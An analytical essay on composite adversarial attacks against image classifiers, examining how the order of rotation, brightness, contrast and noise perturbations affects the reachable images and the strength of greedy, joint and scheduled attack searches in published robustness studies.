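Whether the order of rotation and translation changes the set of reachable images depends on how the budget limits the shift. Shifting by t and then rotating gives the same image as rotating and then shifting by Rt, where R is the rotation, apart from edge and interpolation effects. Rotating a shift does not change its length, so if the budget limits that length, as it does where Li and colleagues study translation, both orders reach the same images even though the two steps do not commute. Engstrom and colleagues limit each axis separately.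 A shift of 3 pixels along both axes, rotated by 30°, becomes about 4.1 pixels along one axis and 1.1 along the other. That exceeds a limit of 3 pixels per axis, so the two reachable sets differ slightly.

In a related definition, Li and colleagues call a transformation "resolvable" if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other parameter. Gaussian blur is resolvable, and the squares of the radii add, so blurs of radius 3 and 4 make a blur of radius 5. The brightness-and-contrast adjustment is also resolvable, but the second brightness shift is divided by the first contrast factor before it is added to the first shift. Repeating a resolvable transformation gives the attacker a larger budget but no new kind of perturbation. Rotation is not resolvable because it involves interpolation.

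### Noise before and after a warp

A warp is any transformation that moves pixels around, such as a rotation, a shift or a flow. Combined with noise it gives an asymmetry that holds for every image and every classifier, and the proof is short. Each pixel of the warped image comes from some point of the original, usually between four pixels. If that point lies a fraction h of the way across and v of the way up, bilinear interpolation, as Jordan and colleagues write it out, gives the new pixel the value

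$$(1-h)(1-v)\,x_{00}+h(1-v)\,x_{10}+(1-h)v\,x_{01}+hv\,x_{11}.$$

The four weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the result is an average. They depend on the angle and the shift, and do not depend on the pixel values. For a fixed angle and shift, T is therefore linear:

$$T(x+\delta)=T(x)+T(\delta).$$

An average of numbers between −ε and ε also lies between −ε and ε. Hence T(δ) is never larger than δ in the ℓ∞ sense, and black corners only add zeros. An image made by noise and then a warp is thus also the warped image plus some noise that is within budget. With N for the noise threat model and W for the warp,

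$$(W\circ N)(x)\subseteq(N\circ W)(x).$$

This still holds with clipping, because clipping can only make the noise smaller and an average of valid pixel values is also valid. So a classifier that withstands every image from "rotate, then add noise" also withstands every image from "add noise, then rotate".

Shifting or rotating an image after adding noise can weaken the noise, because interpolation averages neighboring pixels. If the noise alternates between +ε and −ε along a row, a half-pixel shift averages one +ε with one −ε at every new pixel, and the noise vanishes. A quarter-pixel shift leaves half its strength, and a whole-pixel shift leaves all of it. Under a rotation, the fractional part of the shift varies across the image, so a checkerboard of noise survives in some patches and fades in others, keeping roughly a quarter of its strength on average. Noise that changes slowly from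 pixel to pixel loses much less.

The attacker cannot choose noise in advance that will alternate between +ε and −ε after any fractional shift. A shifted pixel has noise of +ε only if both of the original pixels it is interpolated from have +ε, and the next pixel has −ε only if both of its original pixels have −ε. The two pairs share a pixel, which cannot have both values.

A whole-pixel shift would preserve the alternating pattern, but in most pictures it would not give the same image as a half-pixel shift. Where a region of 0.2 meets a region of 0.8, a half-pixel shift creates a pixel of 0.5, and noise of 8/255 is much too small to make up the difference. Shifting by half a pixel and then adding alternating noise therefore produces an image that no choice of shift and noise can produce in the reverse order.

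The theorem concerns what an attacker can reach, which an actual search may not find. In experiments, Hsiung and colleagues mostly found higher success rates when noise was applied last, while Jordan and colleagues found no significant effect of order.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) reports an earlier experiment that transformed images after adding adversarial noise. Changing the brightness or contrast rarely undid the attack. Blur, JPEG compression and random noise undid it more often, but not every time. The result for blur fits the derivation, since blur averages neighbouring pixels as a warp does, whereas a brightness change leaves the adversarial noise intact and a contrast change rescales it along with the picture. Averaging does not explain the result for random noise, however, because adding noise does not average pixels.

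Some of the theory about combined attacks does not capture this asymmetry. In their proofs about linear classifiers, Tramèr and Boneh replace RT with a swap, in which the attacker exchanges the input most strongly tied to the label with another from a limited set of positions and leaves the rest in place. Rowe and colleagues use the same model. A swap moves noise without averaging it, so the moved noise can still be anything within budget and both orders reach the same images. Rowe and colleagues defend the swap as an abstraction of nearest-neighbour interpolation, where each new pixel copies the closest old one, but their experiments use bilinear interpolation, for which the two orders differ.

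The nesting holds whenever the other transformation, with its parameters fixed, never increases the ℓ∞ distance between two images, even if that transformation is not linear. Blur and a brightness shift with clipping both meet this condition. This is why, in the earlier example, noise added after brightening could produce the pixel of 0.97, while noise added before brightening was lost.

### Why contrast gives no such nesting

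Contrast is also linear, but instead of averaging pixels, it multiplies any noise already in the image by c, as in the earlier example of two grey pixels. The noise grows when c exceeds 1 and shrinks when c is below 1, so each order can produce pixel values that the other cannot. At the usual noise budget of 8/255, a pixel of value 0.5 can end anywhere between 0.319 and 0.681 if contrast is applied first, and between 0.328 and 0.691 if noise is applied first.

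Allowing the attacker only to reduce contrast, or only to increase it, would restore the nesting. With reductions only, every image produced by noise followed by contrast could also be produced in the reverse order, as with a warp. With increases only, the containment would run the other way, as long as no pixel reached the limit of 1. The usual budget allows both, so the more dangerous order depends on whether the classifier is more vulnerable to the brighter pixels that only applying contrast last can produce or the darker ones that only applying noise last can produce.

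## Choosing the perturbations in turn or all at once

An attacker who rotates an image and then adds noise can choose the angle first and fit the noise to the rotated image, choose the noise first and look for an angle that suits it, or adjust both together. In each case, the rotation is applied before the noise. The order of optimisation, in which the attacker chooses the parameters, affects only which images in the reachable set the attacker finds, not the set itself, which is determined by the order of application. It can therefore change a model's measured robust accuracy without changing how robust the model is.

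A greedy search chooses each perturbation in turn and keeps the earlier ones fixed, while a joint search chooses all of them at once. Published attacks use both kinds of search, as well as some compromises between them.

### Four searches

Component-wise PGD, the method of Hsiung and colleagues, is greedy. It works through the perturbations in the order they act on the image. For hue, then rotation, then noise, it runs as follows.

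1. Pick a random hue shift within the budget and apply it to the original image.
2. Improve the hue shift with ten steps of PGD on that one parameter.
3. Keep that hue shift. Pick a random angle, rotate the recoloured image, and improve the angle in the same way.
4. Keep that angle too, and run ten steps of PGD for the noise on the recoloured and rotated image.

Each step covers an eighth of the parameter's interval, so ten steps are enough to cross it. But while the search is adjusting the hue, it measures the loss on an image that has no rotation or noise yet. It finds a hue shift that raises the loss a lot by itself, which may not be the best one once the rotation and noise are added.

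Component-wise PGD also optimises the perturbations in the order they are applied. Comparing two orders of application under this search therefore changes the order of optimisation too.

The search that Jordan and colleagues use is joint. At each step they compute the loss at the end of the whole chain and work backwards to get its gradient with respect to every parameter. An optimiser called Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, updates all of them together, and a projection returns each to its own budget. This continues until the loss converges, with a minimum of 100 iterations. For a rotation by angle a followed by noise δ, the two methods update the angle using different gradients:

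$$\text{greedy: }\ \nabla_a L\big(T_a(x)\big),\qquad\qquad \text{joint: }\ \nabla_a L\big(T_a(x)+\delta\big).$$

Here L is the loss as a function of the image alone. In the joint search, each update to the angle or the noise depends on the current value of the other.

Tramèr and Boneh alternate between the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise vectors in their shared-budget attack. An ℓ∞ step moves every pixel value by the same amount, but the steepest ℓ1 step changes only the value with the largest gradient, so ordinary PGD is very slow for ℓ1. Their replacement, SLIDE (sparse ℓ1 descent), changes all the values whose gradients rank above a chosen percentile, except those at 0 or 1 that the step would push out of range.

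Alternation is less short-sighted than greedy search because it updates each vector again after the other has changed. If the split of the budget is fixed and we ignore the limits of the pixel range, alternation has the same possible stopping points as a joint gradient search. To first order, the gain from a small joint step is the sum of the gains from its two parts, so if neither vector can be improved alone, the two can't be improved together. The two methods may still end at different stopping points.

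Rowe and colleagues use a strategy they call "Worst-on-Worst" for RT followed by ℓ∞ noise. They first find the rotation and translation with the highest loss, from ten random settings during training or from their grid of 300 during evaluation. Then they run a noise attack only on the resulting image. They point out that this assumes the image with the highest loss before noise is added will also have the highest loss afterward.

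Other researchers avoid that assumption by using more computation. For ℓ∞ noise with RT, Tramèr and Boneh attack every rotated image they sample before picking the worst. Engstrom and colleagues similarly combine PGD with a grid of rotations and translations to find the setting that works best with the noise. Rowe and colleagues use 20 steps of PGD and a grid of 300 rotated images for CIFAR-10. Attacking every image in that grid would take 6,000 gradient steps per test image, while Worst-on-Worst takes 20, plus 300 ordinary evaluations of the model to choose the rotation.

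### Why rotations get a grid

Rotations get separate treatment because gradient methods search them badly, both on ordinarily trained networks and on networks trained against adversarial noise. The CIFAR-10 network that Engstrom and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ noise has 80.21% accuracy on unaltered images. A gradient search over rotations and translations reduced its accuracy to 33.24%, choosing the worst of ten random settings reduced it to 19.38%, and searching the full grid reduced it to 6.02%.

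The loss on MNIST has low peaks that trap a gradient search and large flat regions where the gradient gives no direction to follow. The angles that fool a network are also scattered, so an angle between two successful ones may well fail.

A grid search is possible because three numbers describe the whole transformation. Engstrom and colleagues needed only 775 settings, whereas trying two values for each of the 3,072 entries of a noise vector would take 2³⁰⁷² images. Trying all 775 settings during training would still be too slow, since it would multiply the running time by nearly 775. Trying ten random settings multiplies it by about six, so both Engstrom and colleagues and Rowe and colleagues train on the worst of ten.

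Grids also require much more computation when the attacker combines several perturbations, since K values for each of N parameters make K^N images. Hsiung and colleagues compared a grid with component-wise PGD on their five semantic perturbations in one fixed order. Their method used ten steps and five restarts per perturbation, or 250 gradient steps in total, while a grid with ten values per parameter would need 100,000 images. Component-wise PGD had the higher success rate and used much less computation. They explain that a grid misses any damaging value that falls between two grid points.

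### An error that greedy search misses

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an attacker can leave an image unrotated or rotate it by 10° in either direction, and can then add noise. The classifier makes an error whenever the loss exceeds 1.

| Rotation | Loss before noise | Highest loss after noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 10° left | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 10° right | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Greedy search turns the image left because 0.5 is the highest loss in the middle column. The best noise then raises the loss to 0.8, but the classifier is still correct. Joint search can find the turn to the right, which has a lower loss before the noise is added but leads to an error afterward. Extra steps or restarts would not help the greedy attacker, who already has the rotation with the highest loss before noise and the best noise for that rotation.

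The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues suggests when this will happen. For small ε, the best ℓ∞ noise raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients at the rotated image. The attacker should therefore choose the angle that maximises

$$L\big(T_a(x)\big)+\varepsilon\,\big\|\nabla L\big(T_a(x)\big)\big\|_1,$$

where the gradient is now with respect to the pixel values. Greedy search maximises only the first term. It goes wrong when a rotation that barely raises the loss moves the image to a place where the loss is steep.

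For a linear classifier with two classes, the noise can shift the weighted sum w·x by ε‖w‖₁ for any rotation, unless clipping interferes. The worst rotation before the noise is then also the worst afterwards, so the assumption behind Worst-on-Worst holds exactly. In a deep network, the gradient changes from one image to the next, so the assumption may not hold.

If the noise comes before the rotation, greedy search can fail even for a linear classifier. The weighted sum becomes w·T(x) + w·T(δ), so the best noise depends on an angle the attacker has not yet chosen. Component-wise PGD fits the noise to the unrotated image, and the rotation then moves the noise away from the weights it was meant to exploit. This search problem adds to the other disadvantage of noise-first chains, which is that noise has a smaller reachable set when a warp follows it.

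### When greedy search did better

In practice greedy search has beaten joint search by a wide margin. Hsiung and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments with Ensemble-PGD, which optimises all the parameters at once for a given order. The table shows attack success rates against their ℓ∞-trained ResNet50. "Scheduled" means the attack also searches for a damaging order.

| Perturbations | Component-wise (greedy) | Joint |
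|---|---|---|
| Hue, saturation, noise (scheduled) | 64.6% | 43.2% |
| Hue, rotation, noise (scheduled) | 78.4% | 54.7% |
| Brightness, contrast, noise (scheduled) | 78.0% | 57.9% |
| Five semantic perturbations (scheduled) | 75.5% | 46.3% |
| All six (random order) | 87.6% | 57.7% |
| All six (scheduled) | 95.8% | 72.0% |

Greedy search had the higher success rate in 83 of 84 comparisons across the twelve models and seven settings. In the other comparison, its success rate was 0.3 percentage points lower.

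A joint search that tried every combination of parameters would succeed on at least the same images as greedy search, because it would also try the parameters that greedy search finds. The gap between 95.8% and 72.0% must therefore come from the optimisers, and is not evidence against choosing the parameters together.

Other figures in the same paper confirm that the joint search was weak. Ordinary PGD with noise alone fooled the undefended ResNet50 on every image the model had classified correctly. The joint search could have matched this by using the same noise and leaving the other five perturbations at "no change", but it succeeded on only 91.5% of those images in scheduled order and 80.7% in random order. Against a ResNet50 that Hsiung and colleagues had trained on combined perturbations in random order, noise alone succeeded on 48.2% of images, while the joint search over all six perturbations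 in random order succeeded on only 39.7%.

Joint search can miss the strongest attack even with many more steps, though the difference is small in the one clear case. Jordan and colleagues tested a network trained with FGSM, and its accuracy was 0.49% under noise alone but 0.69% under noise combined with rotation and translation. With a perfect search, accuracy under the combined attack would have been no higher than under noise alone.

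It is unclear whether the comparison by Hsiung and colleagues was fair. They say they repeated the same experiments with simultaneous optimisation, but do not report how many steps or restarts the joint search used. If it also took ten steps, it computed ten gradients on each pass, while component-wise PGD computed 60, ten for each of six perturbations. Greedy search would then have had six times the computation and six times as many altered images to test for an error. Jordan and colleagues ran their joint search for at least 100 steps.

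Hsiung and colleagues suggest that joint search does worse because it optimises more variables at once. That could explain some of the gap for the five semantic perturbations, where the number of variables rises from one to five. The explanation is less convincing when noise is included, because the noise alone has 3,072 variables and the semantic parameters add only five.

A more likely cause is that the perturbations interfere with one another during the search. Each step of component-wise PGD rotates the hue by 45° and the image by 2.5°. If the joint search used the same step sizes, PGD had to fit the noise to an image whose colours and edges moved at every step. In a greedy search with noise last, the colours and edges stay fixed while PGD optimises the noise. Smaller steps for the semantic parameters might close much of the gap, but nobody seems to have tested this with equal computation.

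An attacker can combine the two by starting the joint search from the greedy result and keeping the best image found so far. This guarantees a result at least as good as greedy search alone, and the joint search might also correct an early choice that turned out badly.

### When a later perturbation undoes an earlier success

Suppose a brightness shift has already fooled the model and saturation comes next. The attacker could keep the error by leaving the saturation unchanged. But component-wise PGD starts saturation at a random value, which may restore the correct answer, and ten steps may not be enough to fool the model again. A later rotation can also blur the noise that caused an error.

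Raising the loss further can also undo an error. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. With three classes, a model that gives the correct label 0.40 and another label 0.60 is wrong, with a loss of 0.92. If the next perturbation changes the probabilities to 0.34 for the correct label and 0.33 for each of the others, the loss rises to 1.08 but the model now classifies the image correctly. An attack that only maximises the loss would select this second image over the first.

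The remedy is to stop early, testing the model after every step and returning the first image that fools it. This image is within the threat model as long as the remaining perturbations are allowed to make no change. Hsiung and colleagues stop early when they evaluate models, and report that not doing so lowers the attack success rate by about 2%, which they attribute to the complicated shape of the loss function. They don't stop early during training, so that the model trains on every perturbation in the chain.

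The 2% measurement error is small compared with the gap between greedy and joint search, but it is avoidable. Unless the attack stops early or records the successful images, a longer chain can make a model look more robust than a shorter one would.

### Chains of attack algorithms

The name "Composite Adversarial Attack" (CAA) refers to two different methods. Hsiung and colleagues use it for a chain of transformations, each with its own budget. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) had already used it for a chain of search algorithms, such as PGD followed by an attack that maximises a different loss. In that paper's ℓ∞ and ℓ2 experiments, all the algorithms in the chain search for noise in the same ball around the original image.

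Each algorithm starts from the image that the previous one produced. Without a further limit, the combined changes would exceed the overall budget. Mao and colleagues therefore add a re-projection step between attacks, which clips or rescales the total change to fit within it.

The order of the algorithms therefore affects the search but not the allowed set. Running PGD second instead of first gives it a different starting point in the same ball. Mao and colleagues argue that the earlier attacks help by moving the image close to a decision boundary, so that later attacks can more easily push it across.

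They use a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best chains found so far, to choose the attacks, their order, their strengths and their numbers of steps. For ℓ∞ noise, each place in the chain has 7 × 8 × 8 = 448 options (six attacks or no attack, eight strengths and eight step counts), so a chain of three has 448³, or about 90 million, possible designs. The chain they found for CIFAR-10 runs 50 steps of an attack called MultiTargeted, another 25 steps of the same attack, and then 125 steps of PGD with a loss based on the margin between the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label. MultiTargeted targets nine wrong labels separately, so the total is 75 × 9 + 125 = 800 gradient evaluations.

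The table gives the results for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.95% | 1,000 |
| Best single attack | 50.12% | 900 |
| Ensemble of three attacks | 49.58% | 800 |
| AutoAttack | 49.25% | 4,850 |
| Chain of three attacks | 49.18% | 800 |

The chain's advantage over AutoAttack is only 0.07 percentage points, or seven images out of 10,000, but it needs about a sixth of the gradient evaluations. The same chain lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did on the six other defended models in the comparison. The count of 800 excludes the search for the chain, which took three days on one GPU, but an evaluator can reuse the chain on other models.

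With the same amount of computation, the chain beat the ensemble by 0.40 points. Some of this difference may come from the choice of attacks rather than from chaining, because the ensemble consisted of MultiTargeted, PGD and the margin-based attack, while the chain ran MultiTargeted twice and left out PGD with the usual loss. Neither method could lose an early success, since Mao and colleagues keep the intermediate images of a chain and count an error if any of them fools the model.

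In *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design* (2022), Sun, Yao and colleagues treat which attacks to use and how to connect them as separate choices. AutoAttack gives each new algorithm the original image if the previous ones failed on it, while the chain of Mao and colleagues passes on the perturbed image. Sun and colleagues use their search to select one of these two options for each algorithm in the sequence. With either option, the final image must stay within the same overall budget.

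Mao and colleagues also test chains with no overall budget, which they call the unrestricted setting. The available attacks include 17 common image corruptions, such as fog and blur, as well as rotations with translations and a noise attack. The test set has 250 pictures of birds and bicycles. Two defended models kept nearly 100% accuracy under each kind of attack alone but fell to around zero under the chains. One successful chain applied fog twice, then noise of up to 16/255.

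This is sequential composition in the earlier sense. A second layer of fog can make the picture foggier than the limit on one layer allows, and the noise is added on top of both, so the chain can produce images that no single attack allows. This larger set of possible images mostly explains the fall from nearly 100% to around zero, whereas the differences of a few tenths of a point for ℓ∞ noise come from better searching a set that hasn't changed.

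Mao and colleagues introduce their method with an example that blurs this distinction. They report that FGSM after a rotation and translation gives a 26% higher error rate than an ensemble of the two attacks. The ensemble keeps whichever single attack works, so it covers only the union of the two sets of perturbed images, while the chain can also add noise to a rotated image. Some of that difference would therefore remain even if both searches were perfect.

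## How much order matters in experiments

Jordan and colleagues report in one sentence that the order of their perturbations had no significant effect on how well the attack worked. Hsiung and colleagues found that reversing a pair of perturbations could change the attack success rate by more than nine percentage points, and they built an algorithm to search for the worst order. Both findings can be right, because order can affect both which images the attacker can reach and how hard the search is, and the two papers used different search methods.

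### Two experiments, two answers

Hsiung and colleagues ran their test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used component-wise PGD to combine noise of up to 4/255 with one semantic perturbation at a time, in both orders. The table gives attack success rates for two ResNet50 networks, one trained against ℓ∞ noise and one that Hsiung and colleagues trained on combined perturbations.

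| Paired with noise | Noise-trained: noise last | Noise first | Gap | Combination-trained: noise last | Noise first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 72.3% | 64.6% | 7.7 | 60.9% | 60.8% | 0.1 |
| Saturation | 52.4% | 49.1% | 3.3 | 59.6% | 58.2% | 1.4 |
| Rotation | 60.6% | 52.5% | 8.0 | 60.8% | 56.5% | 4.2 |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 50.9% | 5.7 | 59.7% | 57.2% | 2.5 |
| Contrast | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.4 | 64.2% | 57.6% | 6.7 |

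(Because of rounding, some gaps differ by 0.1 from the difference between the rates beside them.) Attacks were stronger with noise last in all ten comparisons. The same was true in all five comparisons for a third network, which had been protected against noise by a form of adversarial training that takes less compute. Its gaps ranged from 2.6 points for saturation to 7.4 for contrast. Most of the gaps are well above the reported uncertainty, which is below one point for everything except hue followed by noise, where it is about two. An ordinarily trained network failed on 99.9% to 100% of images in either order, which is too close to the maximum for an effect of order to show.

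Jordan and colleagues worked on CIFAR-10 and combined noise of up to 8/255 with rotation, translation or flow. They give no figures for the orders they compared and do not say which networks they used for the comparison. The choice of network matters because several of theirs, too, had almost no accuracy left for order to affect. Noise alone reduced the accuracy of their undefended network to 0.00% and that of a network trained against flows to 0.36%. Their noise-trained network kept 38.14% accuracy under noise and 18.70% under noise with rotation and translation, so a gap of eight points would have been hard to overlook there.

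Jordan and colleagues apply noise first in all the combined results they report. A warp followed by noise can reach every image that noise followed by a warp can reach, so the 18.70% is also an upper bound on the network's true accuracy when the warp comes first. If order did matter, the attacker could do more than their tables show.

The two papers disagree directly only about rotation. Hsiung and colleagues found the largest gap with contrast, but Jordan and colleagues did not test contrast or any other change of colour or brightness.

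The effect of order can be visible in a single picture. Hsiung and colleagues show a photograph of a warplane that a noise-trained network classifies correctly when noise comes first and the five semantic perturbations follow. The network misclassifies it when noise comes fourth, after hue, saturation and rotation. However, the attack recomputed its parameters for each order, so the two pictures differ in more than the order.

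Visitors to the CARBEN web page can make similar comparisons on a noise-trained network, using images that Hsiung and colleagues generated in advance for every combination and order. A separate panel has sliders for the strength of each perturbation, but the order is fixed, with noise first and rotation last. A visitor who uses only the sliders therefore sees noise in what is usually its weakest position.

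### Where the gaps could come from

Brightness is the most informative case because applying brightness and noise in either order gives the same image unless pixels are clipped at 0 or 1. The 5.7-point gap in success for the noise-trained network must therefore come from clipping, the search, or both.

Clipping could account for much of the effect of order. A brightness shift of +0.2 erases earlier noise on every pixel with a value above 0.8 + 4/255, and a shift of −0.2 does the same on dark pixels. Photographs often contain large areas of bright sky or deep shadow, so noise added first may be lost over much of the picture.

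The search also works better when noise comes last, because component-wise PGD fits early noise to the image before the brightness shift changes it. Early noise is also at a disadvantage because of a small quirk in the published pseudocode, which tests the image before each of the ten updates but not after the tenth. If another perturbation follows, the program applies it at its starting value before the next test, so it never tests the finished noise by itself.

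For rotation, both causes can act without any clipping. Applying noise first makes the reachable set smaller, because interpolation weakens the noise. It also makes the noise fit poorly, because component-wise PGD fits it to edges that the rotation then moves. The joint search of Jordan and colleagues avoids this poor fit by taking the later rotation into account. If poorly fitted noise caused most of the 8.0-point gap, a joint search would remove most of the gap, and Jordan and colleagues would see little effect of order. Their noise may also have varied slowly from pixel to pixel, in which case interpolation would have weakened it only slightly.

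The gap is 2.3 points larger for rotation than for brightness, but this difference is not a reliable estimate of the effect of interpolation. The search probably loses more with rotation, because rotation moves the noise while a brightness shift leaves it in place. Clipping also contributes to the brightness gap and hardly affects rotation.

Contrast has the largest gap, although neither order's reachable set contains the other. A likely reason is that reducing the contrast makes later noise stronger relative to the picture:

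$$cx+\delta=c\left(x+\frac{\delta}{c}\right).$$

If a classifier ignored overall contrast, reducing an image's contrast to 0.7 and then adding noise of 4/255 would have the same effect on it as adding noise of 5.7/255 to the original. Adding the noise first gives c(x + δ), which would have the same effect as adding noise of 4/255 to the original, whatever the value of c.

The results fit this explanation fairly well. Noise alone fools the noise-trained network on 46.3% of images, and noise followed by contrast fools it on 48.8%, so the later contrast step adds little. The network trained on combinations is fooled by contrast alone on only 3.3% of images, but its gap for contrast remains at 6.7 points, while its gap for hue almost disappears. Training a network to resist contrast changes does not protect it from the extra relative noise that low contrast allows.

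Saturation has the smallest gap for the noise-trained network. Raising the saturation by a factor of 1.3 spreads a pixel's three colour values further apart, which can enlarge earlier noise, by up to 1.6 times in the pixel's weaker colours. Applying noise first can therefore produce some images that applying it last can't, which may offset part of the disadvantage of going first.

All these gaps come from a rather weak search. To save time, Hsiung and colleagues used ordinary PGD for the noise in combined attacks. They also ran AutoAttack with noise alone, which fooled the noise-trained network on 53.6% of images. An attacker with two perturbations can always leave one unused, so the true success rate of every pair must be at least 53.6%. Yet four of the five noise-first results in the table are lower, as is the result for saturation followed by noise. For the network trained on combinations,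 AutoAttack's 65.1% is higher than all ten combined results. For noise followed by contrast on the noise-trained network, the search missed at least 4.8 points, about half the order gap for that pair. A better search would raise the noise-last figures too, so the gap might not shrink by the same amount.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

An experimenter could take the images that fool the model when the noise comes last but not when it comes first, and check whether applying the noise first could have produced the same altered images.

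For brightness, if no pixel was clipped, some permitted noise added before the shift would always have led to the same final values. If some pixels were clipped, the experimenter has to check pixel by pixel whether such noise exists. Wherever it does, the search failed to find it.

For rotation by a known angle a, the successful image is T_a(x) + δ, and noise first can match it if some earlier noise δ′ satisfies

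$$T_a(\delta')=\delta,\qquad \|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,$$

with x + δ′ inside the valid pixel range. Since T_a is linear, this is a linear programme, a standard type of problem that software can solve exactly. If a solution exists, the noise-first attacker could have used that image and failed to find it.

If there is no solution, the attacker cannot reach that image with that angle, but might still reach a different one that fools the classifier. The experimenter would therefore have to run a strong noise-first search on the remaining images, trying every angle on a grid and computing the noise gradient through the rotation each time. The number of images on which this search fails would be the best estimate of how many successful attacks the smaller reachable set prevents. It would be an upper estimate, because even a strong search can miss attacks that would succeed.

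A less demanding version would repeat the experiments in the two-perturbation table with one change. The attack would fit the early noise through the later perturbation instead of to the unfinished image, with the same number of gradient steps in both orders. If the rotation gap fell from eight points to one or two, that would largely explain why Jordan and colleagues saw no effect.

### Searching for the worst order

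An attacker with n perturbations can apply them in n! orders. Two perturbations have two possible orders and three have six, so the attacker can try them all. Six perturbations have 720, and running a full attack for each order would be slow. Hsiung and colleagues replace the choice between orders with a table of weights that the attacker can adjust using gradients.

The table is a matrix Z with a row for each position in the sequence and a column for each perturbation. The entry z_ij is the weight of perturbation j at position i. Every row and every column adds up to 1. In a definite order, each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Intermediate values are also allowed, so the attack can move gradually from one order towards another.

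To find out which way to move the weights, the attack builds a "surrogate" image. At each position it applies every perturbation to the current surrogate and takes the weighted average of the results:

$$x^{i}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}z_{ij}\,A_j(x^{i-1}),\qquad x^0=x.$$

Take contrast multiplied by 1.3 as the first perturbation, a brightness shift of +0.2 as the second, and

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix},$$

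which leans towards applying contrast first. For a pixel of 0.5, contrast gives 0.65 and brightness gives 0.70, so the surrogate after the first position is 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.665. From there, contrast gives 0.8645 and brightness gives 0.865. Their weighted average is about 0.865.

Neither real order produces this value: contrast first gives 0.85 and brightness first gives 0.91. Multiplying out the weights shows what the surrogate contains.

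| Sequence | Weight | Final pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast, then brightness | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Brightness, then contrast | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Contrast twice | 0.21 | 0.845 |
| Brightness twice | 0.21 | 0.90 |

So 42% of the weight belongs to sequences that use one perturbation twice and leave out the other, which the attacker is not allowed to do. This share can be much larger with more perturbations. If six perturbations have equal weights at every position, the 720 sequences that use each perturbation once have only about 1.5% of the weight, because there are 6⁶ = 46,656 possible sequences. With rotation, the surrogate also contains faint copies of the picture at different angles. The method uses a weighted sum of altered images to choose a sequence, although sums and sequences generally give different images.

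The attack uses the surrogate only to choose the order. It then applies the perturbations one after another in that order, so a poor surrogate can lead to a weak order but not to an image outside the threat model.

After computing the loss on the surrogate, the attack updates the weights by

$$Z\leftarrow S\left(\exp\left(Z+\frac{\partial L}{\partial Z}\right)\right).$$

The exponential makes every entry positive. S stands for Sinkhorn normalisation, which divides each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeats. This brings the row and column sums close to 1. Hsiung and colleagues stop after 20 rounds.

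If the loss in the example rises by 1 for each unit of pixel value, applying brightness first is better for the attacker, and the weight of contrast in the first position falls from 0.70 to 0.59. Almost all of this fall occurs because the formula takes the exponential of the old weights, which pulls them towards equality. The weight would have fallen to 0.60 even if the loss did not depend on the order. The loss would have to rise about 15 times as steeply for one update to reverse the order.

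The last step turns the weights back into a definite order. Taking the largest weight in each row, as one of the paper's formulas does, could put the same perturbation in two positions. Hsiung and colleagues say they use the Hungarian algorithm, which avoids this by choosing the complete order with the highest total weight. The attack then runs component-wise PGD in that order. If the classifier is still correct, the attack updates the weights and tries again, up to five times.

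With three perturbations, it would be easy to test all six orders and count how often this method finds the worst one. For six perturbations, a random sample of the 720 orders would give a rougher check.

### Random order against scheduled order

Hsiung and colleagues compare their scheduler with random shuffling. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

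| Model | Five semantic: random | Scheduled | All six: random | Scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary training | 59.7% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50, trained on noise | 31.5% | 21.3% | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| ResNet50, trained on combinations in random order | 69.9% | 66.0% | 30.0% | 18.8% |
| WideResNet34, trained on noise with the TRADES loss | 16.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% | 1.5% |

On ImageNet, scheduling the order of all six perturbations reduced the noise-trained network's accuracy from 7.1% to 2.8%. Hsiung and colleagues reported that this scheduling raised attack success by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet across models and combinations of perturbations.

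They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with all six perturbations ten times from different starting points, and compared the results using t-tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference this large. They report a p-value below 0.001 for every model, although the result for ordinarily trained networks isn't very informative because their accuracy is 0.0% either way. Random starting points therefore don't explain the difference. But the t-tests can't show whether the scheduler did better because it chose better orders or because it had more attempts.

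The number of attempts could easily decide the result. Of the images that the noise-trained ResNet50 had classified correctly, 12.4% survived the attack with random orders and 4.2% survived it with scheduled orders. If a second random attempt were independent of the first and just as likely to succeed, only about 1.5% would survive both. Attempts on the same image are not independent, because some images are harder to attack than others, but even one extra attempt might remove much of the gap.

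The random and scheduled versions probably got the same number of rounds. In the pseudocode, they share one loop, where after a failed round the random version shuffles a new order and the scheduled version updates its matrix. In *Composite-Adv*, the code released with the paper, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues also call both versions with the same settings, including ten steps per perturbation. The paper's text is less clear because it mentions the maximum of five rounds only for scheduling. Training a ResNet50 took 28 hours with scheduled orders and 16 with random ones, but building the surrogate images also takes time, so the difference doesn't show whether scheduling got more rounds.

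If both versions had five rounds, much of the scheduler's advantage on six perturbations may have come from putting noise late. A random order puts noise last one time in six, so the chance that noise never comes last in five shuffles is (5/6)⁵, or about 40%. An attack that always put noise last and shuffled the other five would be a useful comparison, because it would need no scheduling matrix.

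That explanation can't account for the result with the five semantic perturbations, which include no noise. Scheduling them still lowered the noise-trained network's accuracy by ten points. Apart from the effects of clipping and the black corners left by rotation, only the order of brightness and contrast changes the image. Five random shuffles include both orders of that pair about 94% of the time. A ten-point gap is surprisingly large if only the images differ.

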